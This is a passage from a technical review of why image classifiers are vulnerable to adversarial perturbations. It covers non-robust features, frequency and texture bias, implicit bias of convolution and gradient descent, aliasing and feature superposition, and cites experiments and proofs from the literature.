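To test the idea on photographs, Ilyas and colleagues tried to build a version of CIFAR-10 without non-robust features. They began with an adversarially trained network, which they assumed relies mainly on robust features. For each training image x, they picked another at random and altered it by gradient descent until the network's last internal layer responded to it almost as it did to x. They then gave the result x's label. Features the robust network ignores should stay as they were in the randomly chosen image, so they should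 have no relation to the new label.

They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on the normal CIFAR-10 test set. As a control, they built another version of the dataset using an ordinary network instead of the robust one.

| Training of the tested network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
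| Ordinary training, images rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt with a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing only the images made an ordinarily trained network much more robust, so vulnerability depends partly on the data. However, the network was still far less robust than the adversarially trained one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with AutoAttack in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* and measured a robust accuracy of about 19% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. In one case with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, accuracy was 12.37% under AutoAttack, compared with 14.35% under PGD. Removing non-robust features in this way therefore accounts for some, but not most, of the robustness that adversarial training provides.

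### Learning from wrongly labelled images

The second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues tests whether perturbations contain useful information:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a wrong target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves each class to the next one on the list. The fixed rule turns every "cat" into "deer" and every "dog" into "frog".
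3. Use PGD to find a perturbation, no longer than 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, that makes the network answer with the target class.
4. Store the perturbed image with the target class as its label.
5. Train a new network on the stored images, then test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

To a person, the training images look mislabelled, except those whose random target happened to be the correct class. Yet the new network classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly after training on random targets, and 43.7% after training with the fixed rule. Guessing would give 10%, and a network trained on the original data scored 95.3%. On a version of ImageNet with nine groups of animals, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%, against 96.6% for normal training.

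The fixed rule is the harder test because the visible content leads to the wrong answer. The network was trained on pictures of dogs labelled "frog", so if it relied on visible content, it would label a test picture of a dog "frog". It could have learned to answer "dog" only from the perturbations. The network gave the correct answer for 43.7% of test images and the answer paired with the visible content in training for 16.2%. When Ilyas and colleagues instead computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network, the result reversed, with 5.8% correct and 65.5% following the visible content.

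This is strong evidence against overfitting as a complete explanation. Tanay and Griffin had suggested that classifiers become fragile by fitting accidental features of their training images, but such features would not help a second network classify new photographs. Ilyas and colleagues also tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a more recently collected test set, where accuracy was still 55% with random targets and 44% with the fixed rule.

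A simple mathematical model shows how the two explanations are related. For two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, the most accurate classifier is

sign( xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ )

The inverse covariance matrix Σ⁻¹ gives a large weight to any direction in which images vary little but the class averages differ slightly. In this model, a classifier that ignored such a direction would make more mistakes. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary also puts weight on a low-variance direction, but that direction contains no information about the class.

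### Shared signals and transfer

If faint signals are properties of the data, networks that learn from similar data should find many of the same ones. A perturbation that reverses these signals for one network will then reverse them for others. This would explain why perturbations transfer between networks and why different networks tend to make the same mistake. In the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues, two classifiers trained on separate samples both rely on the faint inputs, so the same perturbation fools both.

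Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea with five network designs. They computed perturbations on a ResNet-50, a common image network, and trained each design on the resulting mislabelled images. They also measured how often the ResNet-50's perturbations fooled a normally trained network of each design. The perturbations more often fooled the designs that had learned more from the mislabelled images. Five designs is a small sample, but this correlation is hard to explain unless the networks share useful features.

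### Fine detail as evidence about the label

The relabelling experiment shows that faint signals exist but not what they look like. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed that many of them are in the fine detail. They used a Fourier transform to split each CIFAR-10 image into a low-frequency part, containing waves of up to r cycles per image, and a high-frequency part containing the rest. With r = 12, the low-frequency part looks almost the same as the original to a person, and the high-frequency part is barely perceptible.

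Wang (2020) found about 600 test images for which a trained network gave the right answer when shown the whole picture or only its high-frequency part, but a wrong answer when shown only its low-frequency part. These images are exceptions in the dataset. Wang denied that networks generally prefer high frequencies, and claimed only that ordinary training gives them no reason to use low frequencies alone.

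Networks learn to use the low frequencies first. After one pass through the data, the network recognised about 40% of the training images using only waves of up to 4 cycles. It learned to use the finer detail later, as its accuracy rose. Wang and colleagues then shuffled the labels, so that the broad shapes no longer predicted them and the network had to memorise each image. Training took about 300 passes instead of 100, and the network learned almost nothing from the lowest frequencies. They concluded that networks learn coarse shapes early because those shapes predict the labels well.

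They also trained networks on only one part of each image and tested them on whole images. Networks trained on the low-frequency part scored from 61.7% (r = 4) to 77.1% (r = 16). Those trained on the high-frequency part scored 20.0% at r = 4 and about 9% to 13% at higher values of r, although they classified at least 93% of their training images correctly. Those networks had never seen a picture with its coarse shapes present, so their low scores don't prove that fine detail is uninformative. In a 2019 debate in the online journal *Distill*, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer showed that a network can learn to classify images from high frequencies alone.

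Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, had earlier measured how much networks depend on such detail. They made two altered copies of CIFAR-10 in which people could still recognise the objects. One kept only waves of up to 11 cycles per image, and the other deleted a random tenth of the waves, the same ones from every image. A 200-layer network had these error rates:

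| Training images | Tested on originals | Tested on low-pass copy | Tested on random-deletion copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 5.22% | 23.37% | 11.26% |
| Low-pass copy | 6.35% | 7.07% | 17.09% |
| Random-deletion copy | 6.47% | 34.19% | 5.90% |
| All three | 5.37% | 7.25% | 6.30% |

The network trained without high frequencies did only about one percentage point worse on the original images, so fine detail added little to accuracy. But the network trained on the originals made over four times as many errors when the fine detail was missing, so it had come to depend on information it hardly needed. Some of the extra errors may instead come from unfamiliar artefacts left by the filtering. A network with 92 layers gave similar results, which suggests that adding depth did not solve the problem. Jo and Bengio also doubted that training on all three versions taught the network what the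 objects are, since some other alteration might expose a new weakness.

Wang and colleagues smoothed the filters in a trained network's first layer to reduce its use of fine detail. Accuracy under PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 rose only from 0.3% to 8.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. They concluded that high-frequency signals are one source of vulnerability but not the only one, which fits later evidence that attacks can also use low frequencies.

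### Texture and shape

Networks can also differ from people in how they use cues that both can detect. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and showed them to people and to four networks. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while the networks ranged from 17.2% for VGG-16 to 42.9% for AlexNet.

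The training images strongly affect whether a network relies on shape or texture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless for predicting the label. A ResNet-50 classified images by shape rather than texture 22% of the time after normal training, and 81% after training on the repainted images. Training on the repainted images also made it more accurate under most kinds of distortion, including added noise, but not under blur. Local detail is enough to do well on the original dataset. A network that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet pictures, but for only 10% of the repainted ones.

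Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that forcing a choice between conflicting cues confounds measurements of texture bias. They suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and compared how much the performance of people and networks fell. Convolutional networks relied mostly on local shape, meaning small pieces of outline, and newer designs and training methods reduced this reliance considerably. On either account, many networks use local evidence where people use the whole object. However, a texture such as elephant skin is plainly visible, so a preference for texture doesn't by itself explain why a network responds to changes that people can't see.

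### Perturbations without useful features

The most direct challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, part of the *Distill* debate. Nakkiran looked for perturbations that would fool one network f but not ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, trained on the same task. For an image with correct label y and target class t, the method minimises

L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

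The first term pushes f towards the wrong class, and the second keeps the other networks' predictions correct. This should remove any evidence for the target class that the networks share.

At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, these perturbations fooled f 98.6% of the time, nearly as often as ordinary PGD. But they made a newly trained network choose the target class only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD. Networks also learned nothing useful from them. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule, the new network classified 2.5% of ordinary images correctly when trained on these perturbations, compared with 23.7% when trained on PGD's.

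In a second example, a network became fragile even though the data contained no faint signals. The images were entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel, where pixel values range from −1 to 1. Nakkiran trained a deep network until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. Changes of 0.01 then reversed its answer on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

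Ilyas and his co-authors replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that they had never claimed that all adversarial perturbations rely on useful features. They argued that fixing a network's accidental errors would still leave it vulnerable through the useful features. They added that Nakkiran's perturbations support their explanation of transfer, because the ones that did not transfer were also the ones from which a new network learned nothing.

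Nakkiran's results do weaken another part of their reply, the claim that networks trained with the fixed rule learn more from the faint signals than from the visible content. This was true of their own data and of Nakkiran's ℓ2 version, but with ordinary PGD at 8/255, Nakkiran's network followed the visible content for 40.4% of test images and the faint signals for 23.7%. Whether a network learns more from the faint signals or the visible content therefore depends on how the experimenter makes the perturbations.

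### Leaks, copies and definitions

Other critics in the *Distill* debate argued that networks in the relabelling experiment could be learning from robust features. With random targets, an image's original visible content has no relation to its new label, so even a slight push towards the target creates a weak but consistent clue. For example, if a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, a perturbation that moves it by 0.1 cannot reverse it but can still make it correlate with the new labels. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) estimated that robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy. The fixed rule prevents this problem because it makes the visible features point consistently to the wrong answer. The lower scores under that rule are therefore the better evidence.

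Eric Wallace suggested that the second network might simply be copying the first through its labels. Engstrom and colleagues answered that the result holds when the two networks have different designs, so the second cannot be copying the first one's weights. It could be copying the features the first network uses, but that would make it accurate on real images only if those features were useful.

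The formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature has a weakness that the experiments do not share. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, pointed out that adding a useful, robust feature to a useless, fragile one gives a combination that counts as useful and non-robust. Nakkiran went further and called the definition vacuous, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that takes the same values on all real images. Engstrom and colleagues accepted that the definition allows Goh's mixed features but noted that these could not produce their experimental result. A perturbation would reverse only the useless component, so a network trained with the fixed rule would still link the useful component to the wrong class.

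### Other training methods

Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features help networks that learn without labels. They trained new networks on the images that Ilyas and colleagues' method rebuilds with an ordinary network, using three training methods: matching different views of the same picture (contrastive learning), filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal signals and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same training method reached with normal images.

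On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller dataset with 200 classes, this ratio was 0.645 for ordinary training with labels, 0.141 for noise removal and 0.074 for contrastive learning. For images rebuilt with a robust network, the ratios were 0.880, 0.861 and 0.775 respectively. Li and colleagues extracted faint signals from networks trained without labels, and these did not carry over to other training methods either. The researchers concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training, much like a meaningless mark that happens to accompany a label.

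*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023), a study of overfitting in adversarial training, replies that these features need only be useful for classification to explain how classifiers behave. This is fair under the original definition, since a feature that predicts the label is useful even if some training methods ignore it. But Li and colleagues' results do limit the explanation of transfer. They found that perturbations transferred well between three different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even networks of the same design. Similar data are therefore not enough to make two networks rely on the same faint signals, and the training objective has a large effect on which ones they learn.

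## The view that network design and gradient descent favour fragile solutions

The signals a network uses depend on more than its training objective. Most modern networks have more weights than training images, so many weight settings classify every training image correctly, but networks with these different settings can respond very differently to a perturbed image. The network's design, its random starting weights and the optimisation method determine which setting training reaches. Researchers call the tendency to reach some settings rather than others implicit bias, because the loss does not specify it. Implicit bias helps to explain why such large networks work well on new images. Some researchers argue that it also steers training towards fragile networks even when robust ones exist.

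### How design selects a solution

The clearest case is a network without ReLUs. However many layers it has, it only computes weighted sums of the pixel values, β·x. Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, start from a 2018 theorem by Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues about which β training finds. In a fully connected layer, each unit has a separate weight for every input. Training a network of such layers favours a β with a small ℓ2 norm, whatever the depth. A convolutional layer instead slides a filter, which is a grid of weights, across the image and computes the same weighted sum at each position. If the filters are as wide as the image, training favours a β that makes this sum small:

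Σ |β̂(u, v)|^(2/L)

Here β̂ is the Fourier transform of β and L is the number of layers.

The exponent arises because a convolution multiplies the strength of each wave in the image by a fixed factor, its gain at that frequency, and stacking layers multiplies their gains. To reach a total gain of s, L equal layers each need a gain of s^(1/L), and together they add L·s^(2/L) to the sum of squared weights. Suppose one β contains a single wave of strength 2 and another contains four waves of strength 1 each. Their ℓ2 norms are equal, but the sums above are 2 and 4 with two layers, and about 1.4 and 4 with four layers. Deeper convolutional networks therefore have a stronger bias towards using few frequencies. The theorem does not determine whether those frequencies are high or low.

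### Small filters and fine detail

Ortega Caro and colleagues argue that the small filters of practical networks, often 3 by 3 pixels, push the bias towards high frequencies. Their reason is the Fourier uncertainty principle: a filter confined to a few pixels must respond to a wide range of frequencies. On a row of 32 pixels, for example, averaging each pixel with its two neighbours multiplies a wave of u cycles by

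(1 + 2·cos(2πu/32)) / 3

This gain is 1 for a uniform row, 1/3 at 8 cycles and −1/3 at 16 cycles, so even this blurring filter passes the finest stripes at a third of their amplitude, with light and dark swapped. Weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 remove the finest stripes but still pass an 8-cycle wave at half its amplitude. Only a wide filter can keep the coarse waves and block all the others.

The uncertainty principle means that any small filter has at least a minimum share of its energy at high frequencies. Ortega Caro and colleagues extend this to a stack of filters by taking the stack's low-frequency share to be at most the product of the individual filters' low-frequency shares, which is not true in general. For example, a filter that leaves the image unchanged has half its energy in the lower half of the frequencies. Two such filters in a row also leave the image unchanged, so their combined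 share is still half, while the bound would make it at most a quarter. Small filters make it easy for a network to use fine detail, but the case that training leads it to do so depends on experiments.

In those experiments, Ortega Caro and colleagues trained several network designs on CIFAR-10 and computed PGD perturbations at 8/255. The perturbations for small-filter convolutional networks had more high-frequency energy than those for fully connected or full-width convolutional ones, and extra depth increased it. The researchers also tested locally connected networks, which use small filters but learn separate weights for each position. Their perturbations had less high-frequency energy, so the effect requires both small filters and the same weights at every position. On a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, the researchers varied the filter width from 3 to 32 pixels. Narrower filters gave β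 a larger high-frequency share, and the difference was greater with three hidden layers than with one.

Another experiment tested which signals each design can pick up. The researchers added a faint pattern to every training and test image, using a different pattern for each class and confining it to a narrow band of frequencies. When the band was low, every design reached nearly 100% accuracy. When it lay at 80% to 90% of the maximum frequency, linear networks had these accuracies:

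| Design | One hidden layer | Three hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 41.4% | 41.2% |
| Full-width convolution | 41.4% | 41.0% |
| Locally connected | 46.2% | 54.7% |
| Small-filter convolution | 53.6% | 98.5% |

Without a hidden pattern, linear networks of these kinds score about 35% to 41%. The deep small-filter network made almost full use of a signal that the deep fully connected network missed. This suggests that implicit bias fits with the view that networks read faint signals in the data, because the design affects which of those signals training picks up. *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the work, reports the same high-frequency bias on CIFAR-100 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The result did not hold on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contain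 little useful fine detail.

Vision transformers use almost no convolution. They cut an image into square patches and combine information from all the patches at once. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained several on CIFAR-10 and compared them with a convolutional network, ResNet-18, whose training they stopped at a similar accuracy of about 80%. The transformers' perturbations had more low-frequency energy, especially with larger patches. A transformer's first layer is still a kind of convolution, because it applies the same weights to every patch. Giving each patch its own weights shifted the perturbations to even lower frequencies. Among pretrained ImageNet networks, they found the highest-frequency perturbations in purely convolutional ones. Networks that mix convolution with transformer layers fell between these and the transformers, as did networks built mainly from fully connected layers.

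These designs changed which perturbations worked but did not make the networks robust. In the abstract of the preprint's fourth version, Ortega Caro and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding small convolutions reduces the high-frequency bias "but not the overall susceptibility to attacks". The journal abstract omits this caveat. PGD at 8/255 succeeded on 99.7% to 100% of images for each of the 18 networks tested. Success rates this close to the ceiling could hide moderate differences that a smaller budget would reveal. Even so, these results show that a network can be fragile without a high-frequency bias.

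### Single waves as universal patterns

A striped pattern can fool a convolutional network because sliding a filter over a wave produces the same wave, possibly stronger, weaker or shifted. In *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) considered stacks of convolutions without ReLUs, with filters that move one pixel at a time and wrap around at the image's edges. They proved that the input change with the largest effect on the output of such a network is a single wave, in some mix of colours. Because the network is linear, this wave changes the output by the same amount for every image. The proof does not hold for networks with ReLUs, but Tsuzuku and Sato expected much of the sensitivity to remain.

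The attack tries each wave on a batch of images and keeps the one that changes the most answers. It needs only the network's answers. It searches over two whole numbers, u and v, whereas an unrestricted universal pattern for CIFAR-10 has 3,072 values to set. At a budget of 10/255 on CIFAR-10, the best wave changed the answers of four convolutional networks on 51% to 82% of images. Random noise within the same budget changed their answers on 5% to 8% of images.

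On ImageNet, Tsuzuku and Sato used the same wave for all four networks they tested. At a strength of 10/255, the wave changed 35% to 50% of answers, compared with 8% to 12% for random noise. Universal patterns that other researchers had optimised using a network's weights changed more, at 46% to 65%.

Two comparisons link this weakness to convolution. Changing one pixel by the full brightness range altered almost no answers, and on most datasets fully connected networks had no frequencies at which they were similarly vulnerable. Neighbouring frequencies had similar effects on convolutional networks, which makes sense because a small filter's gain changes slowly with frequency. The most damaging waves often had frequencies below the highest, and ImageNet networks were most sensitive to low and middle frequencies. A design's sensitivity to waves therefore does not by itself explain a bias towards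 the highest frequencies.

### Reducing the gains with Absum

If sensitivity to waves comes from large gains, a penalty on the gains should reduce it. The largest gain of a convolutional layer is its spectral norm, but limiting this directly takes a lot of computation. A cheaper method, the ℓ1 penalty, adds up the absolute values of a filter's weights, a total that no gain can exceed. A strong ℓ1 penalty drives the weights towards zero, however, and stops the network from learning. Kanai, Ida and colleagues (2019), in *Absum*, proposed a looser penalty, the absolute value of the sum:

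λ · |Σ k(a, b)|

Here k(a, b) are the filter's weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Kanai and colleagues reasoned that most filters receive their inputs from ReLUs, which never produce negative numbers, so the effects of positive and negative weights partly cancel.

This sum is exactly the filter's gain for a uniform image. It does not limit the gain at other frequencies. The weights −1, 2 and −1 add up to zero, for example, so they incur no penalty, but they multiply the finest stripes by 4. Protection against other waves therefore had to be tested, and Kanai and colleagues did so with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using waves at 10/255:

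| Method | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy over all waves | Accuracy under the worst wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay (penalty on squared weights) | 94.7% | 69.1% | 11.4% |
| ℓ1 penalty | 93.4% | 66.4% | 15.6% |
| Absum | 89.7% | 79.1% | 53.9% |
| Limit on the spectral norm | 88.4% | 85.6% | 74.0% |

Absum ran about ten times faster than the spectral-norm limit, but clean accuracy was five percentage points lower than with weight decay. It did not improve accuracy under PGD unless the researchers combined it with adversarial training. Even then, accuracy at 8/255 was 49.4%, compared with 48.8% for adversarial training without a weight penalty. A network can lose much of its sensitivity to single waves and still be fragile to perturbations computed for each image.

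### Aliasing

Convolutional networks usually shrink the image as they process it, often by computing a filter's output only at every second position. Shrinking a row from 32 values to 16 lowers the highest frequency it can hold from 16 cycles to 8. Without blurring, finer waves do not disappear but turn into false coarse ones. This effect is called aliasing, and it is why a finely striped shirt can show broad, shimmering bands on television. At every second pixel, a wave of 14 cycles has exactly the same values as a wave of 2 cycles:

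cos(2π · 14b/16) = cos(2π · 2b/16) for every whole number b

Keeping only every s-th value in a row of N values merges all waves whose frequencies differ by a multiple of N/s, so fine patterns can merge with broad ones. An attacker can therefore add fine stripes that a person barely notices and disturb what later layers process as a broad shape. Tsuzuku and Sato proved that the most sensitive input directions of a layer that shrinks the image this way are mixtures of the waves it merges.

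The standard remedy is to blur the image before shrinking it. Weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 reduce the 14-cycle wave to about 4% of its strength, while a plain three-pixel average leaves 28%. Blurring also weakens real detail that might help identify an object. A network could learn to blur, but ordinary training encourages this only if aliasing causes errors on the training images. Aliasing cannot explain all of the vulnerability. Fully connected networks do not shrink the image by skipping positions, yet PGD fooled those of Ortega Caro and colleagues on every image.

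### Proofs that gradient descent can miss a robust network

Gradient descent can also favour fragile solutions in networks without convolution. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units,

N(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

where the sign of N(x) gives one of two classes. They replaced gradient descent with gradient flow, an idealised version that takes infinitely small steps. Once the network classifies all the training examples correctly with a low enough loss, its weights grow without limit. Earlier theorems show that the proportions between the weights then approach a point that meets the basic conditions for solving this problem:

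minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ·N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

Here θ is the list of all weights and biases, and yᵢ is the label, +1 or −1. Training therefore favours small weights that still give each example a high enough score. In a linear classifier without a bias term, the smallest such weights also put the boundary as far as possible from the examples. This is not true of a network with hidden units.

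Vardi and colleagues illustrate the difference with d training examples, where d is also the number of inputs. Each example has the value √d in a different position and zeros elsewhere, and half the examples belong to each class. They compare two networks that have one hidden unit per example and give every example the correct score of +1 or −1:

| Network | Weights of unit j | Bias | Perturbation needed (ℓ2 length) | Length for d = 3,072 |
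|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 2xⱼ/d | −1 | √d/2 | 27.7 |
| Fragile | xⱼ/d | 0 | At most 2√2 | 2.8 |

The fragile network has smaller weights and biases, so it is the better solution to the minimisation problem. The robust network's biases keep each hidden unit well below its threshold for every example but its own, whereas each unit in the fragile network is exactly at its threshold for all the other examples, so a slight increase in its input activates it. A perturbation can raise the d/2 units of the opposite class by 4/d each, which changes the score by 2 and reverses the classification. Small effects add up as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, but over hidden units instead of pixels.

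The general theorem covers training examples of equal length that lie nearly at right angles to each other. In every network that gradient flow can approach, a single perturbation, added to examples of one class and subtracted from those of the other, reverses the classification of every training example. With enough examples, this perturbation is much shorter than the length of roughly √d that a robust network could withstand. It depends only on the training data, so the same perturbation also works on networks of different widths.

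The theorem applies only when there are fewer training examples than input dimensions (d). In experiments on random data with up to d^1.5 examples, a single small perturbation still reversed the network's answer on at least 92% of them. Widening the network from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new examples and much larger training sets. Its data form k clusters, each with one label, whose centres have length √d and lie nearly at right angles to one another. With at least k·ln²(d) training examples, gradient flow leads to a network that classifies almost all new examples correctly. If each class has a fixed share of the clusters, a universal perturbation of order √(d/k) in length still reverses nearly all of that network's answers. Yet a network of the same type can be equally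 accurate and withstand perturbations of length up to √d/8. Near any example, this robust network responds only to changes in the direction of that example's cluster, while the trained network responds to changes in all k cluster directions.

These proofs show that fragility can arise even when the data allow a simple robust solution. If the clusters are tight, for instance, copying the label of the nearest training example would be accurate and robust. But the data are far simpler than real photographs, since a linear classifier can separate the clusters, and the networks have only one hidden layer. The proofs also require inputs with many values relative to the number of clusters. If the noise within clusters has a standard deviation of 1 per input value, an ImageNet-sized input has too few values even for two clusters. If the standard deviation is 1/√d, where d is the number of input values,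 and the cluster centres are exactly at right angles, a CIFAR-10-sized input allows at most nine clusters.

### Slow convergence to a robust boundary

Gradient descent may also be heading towards a robust solution but take too long to reach it. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a case small enough to follow exactly, with two ReLU units and two training examples at −1 and 1 on a line. The most robust boundary is at 0, halfway between the examples. Once the network classifies both correctly with a low enough loss, gradient descent approaches this boundary from almost any starting point. Late in training, the boundary is at

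x* = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂)

The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the starting weights. The denominator grows only as ln(t), where t is the number of steps, because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the scores grow. The distance from the best boundary therefore shrinks as 1/ln(t), so halving it requires roughly squaring the number of steps.

The numerator settles at 1 or more in about 10% of successful runs with standard random starting weights. When it settles at 1, the boundary takes more than 10⁴⁰ steps to come within 0.01 of the best position. But it comes within 0.1 after a million steps of size 0.05, so slow convergence reduces this network's robustness by less than a tenth of the best possible value. This problem is much milder than the one Frei and colleagues identified, where further training does not lead to a robust network.

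The bias towards fragile solutions depends on the network's design as well as the optimisation method. Smorodinsky and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Hancheng Min and René Vidal that gradient flow finds robust networks on clustered data if the hidden units use a polynomial version of the ReLU.

### Two meanings of frequency

Neural networks also have a spectral bias, meaning they learn slowly varying functions first and add rapid variation later. This does not contradict the claim that training favours high frequencies, because that claim is about spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness or colour varies across a single image. Spectral bias is about how quickly the network's output varies as its input moves through the space of possible images.

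A function can be high-frequency in one sense and low-frequency in the other. Let c be a fine checkerboard pattern and let f(x) = c·x. Then f depends only on the finest detail in an image, but it is linear, so its output never oscillates as the image changes. Let m(x) be the image's average brightness and g(x) = sin(1000·m(x)). Then g depends only on the coarsest property of the image, but it oscillates rapidly as the image gets brighter. Spectral bias makes f much easier to learn than g. But a network that relies on f can be fragile, because adding a faint checkerboard to the image can shift f substantially.

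Networks also tend to learn coarse spatial detail first, as Wang and colleagues found. A separate reason for this is that coarse waves are much stronger than fine ones in photographs, and gradient descent adjusts weights faster when their inputs are stronger. Ortega Caro and colleagues tracked the perturbations that fooled a ResNet-18 during training on CIFAR-10. Early on, these perturbations were mostly low-frequency. As accuracy rose, they shifted to higher frequencies and became smaller, so the network became more fragile.

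## The view that overlapping internal features interfere

A network's fragility may also come from how it stores information between input and output. Each layer passes on a list of numbers, called its activations. If a layer has to represent more features than it has numbers, some features must share the same numbers. An attacker may be able to exploit this overlap.

### Features as directions

The activations of a layer with n units are a point in n-dimensional space. Here a feature, such as the presence of whiskers, is a direction in that space. This is narrower than the definition used by Ilyas and colleagues, for whom any function of the image counts as a feature. If vᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and aᵢ is how strongly the feature is present, then the activations are

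h = Σ aᵢvᵢ

A space of n dimensions has room for at most n directions at right angles to each other. If a network stores M features and M is larger than n, some directions must overlap, so that vᵢ·vⱼ is not zero. This is called superposition. The average squared overlap between two different directions is then at least

(M − n) / (n(M − 1))

For 1,000 features in 500 dimensions, the typical overlap is at least 0.03. Such ratios of features to dimensions are common. For example, a ResNet-18 computes scores for ImageNet's 1,000 classes from only 512 numbers, as Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*.

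Overlap does little harm if most features are absent from most images. For example, a network can store two features in a single number, h = a₁ − a₂. One ReLU unit applied to h recovers the first feature, and another applied to −h recovers the second. Both outputs are correct when only one feature is present, but if both features are equally strong, they cancel and the network misses them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the errors become negligible as the features become rarer, whereas a purely linear readout always loses at least half of each feature's variation.

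### How small overlaps add up

To read feature j, a later layer can project the activations onto its direction:

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j

The first term is the feature's true strength, and the sum is interference from every other active feature.

Suppose a layer stores 1,000 features in 500 dimensions, and the "cat" direction has an overlap of +0.03 with 500 of the other features and −0.03 with the remaining 499. An ordinary picture without a cat activates 20 other features at strength 1. Some raise the cat reading and others lower it, so the interference is typically about 0.13. A threshold of 0.5 removes nearly all of these false readings.

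An attacker now raises each of the 500 features with positive overlap by only 0.05. Each adds 0.0015 to the cat reading, but together they add 0.75, so the layer detects a cat although the cat feature is absent. Raising 500 features chosen at random would typically shift the reading by only about 0.02. This is the arithmetic of Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, applied to internal features instead of pixels.

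How much the attacker gains depends on the kind of limit. In this example, no single feature may change by much. If the limit applied instead to the ℓ2 length of the whole change, the best pattern would raise the cat reading only about 1.4 times as much as changing the cat feature alone. For evenly spread directions, this factor is √(M/n). In practice the limit applies to pixels, so the gain also depends on how earlier layers turn pixels into features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) adds that the effect can compound, because false activations in one layer become inputs to the next.

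### Controlling superposition in toy models

The idea comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, who studied a network small enough to measure superposition exactly. Gorton and Lewis used a version with 100 input features and 20 hidden units. It compresses the input x and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i, and a negative bias b acts as a threshold. The columns that the network learns have a length of about 1, so the sum of all squared weights divided by 20 is roughly the number of features per dimension. A value above 1 means superposition.

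Without superposition, the combined weights for the first output are (1, 0, 0, 0, …), so only the first input affects it. With superposition, they are more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), so an attacker can move the first output by changing the other inputs. Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They were reluctant to say how far this explains adversarial perturbations in practice.

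Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition through sparsity, the probability that an input feature is zero. They trained 30 models, ranging from one in which every feature was always present to one in which each was present 10% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition. The researchers then attacked each model with a one-step gradient perturbation whose ℓ2 length was 10% of the average input's. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the models arranged their features in opposite pairs. The dip probably occurs because activating one feature in a pair pushes the reading of the other below zero, and the ReLU then sets it to zero.

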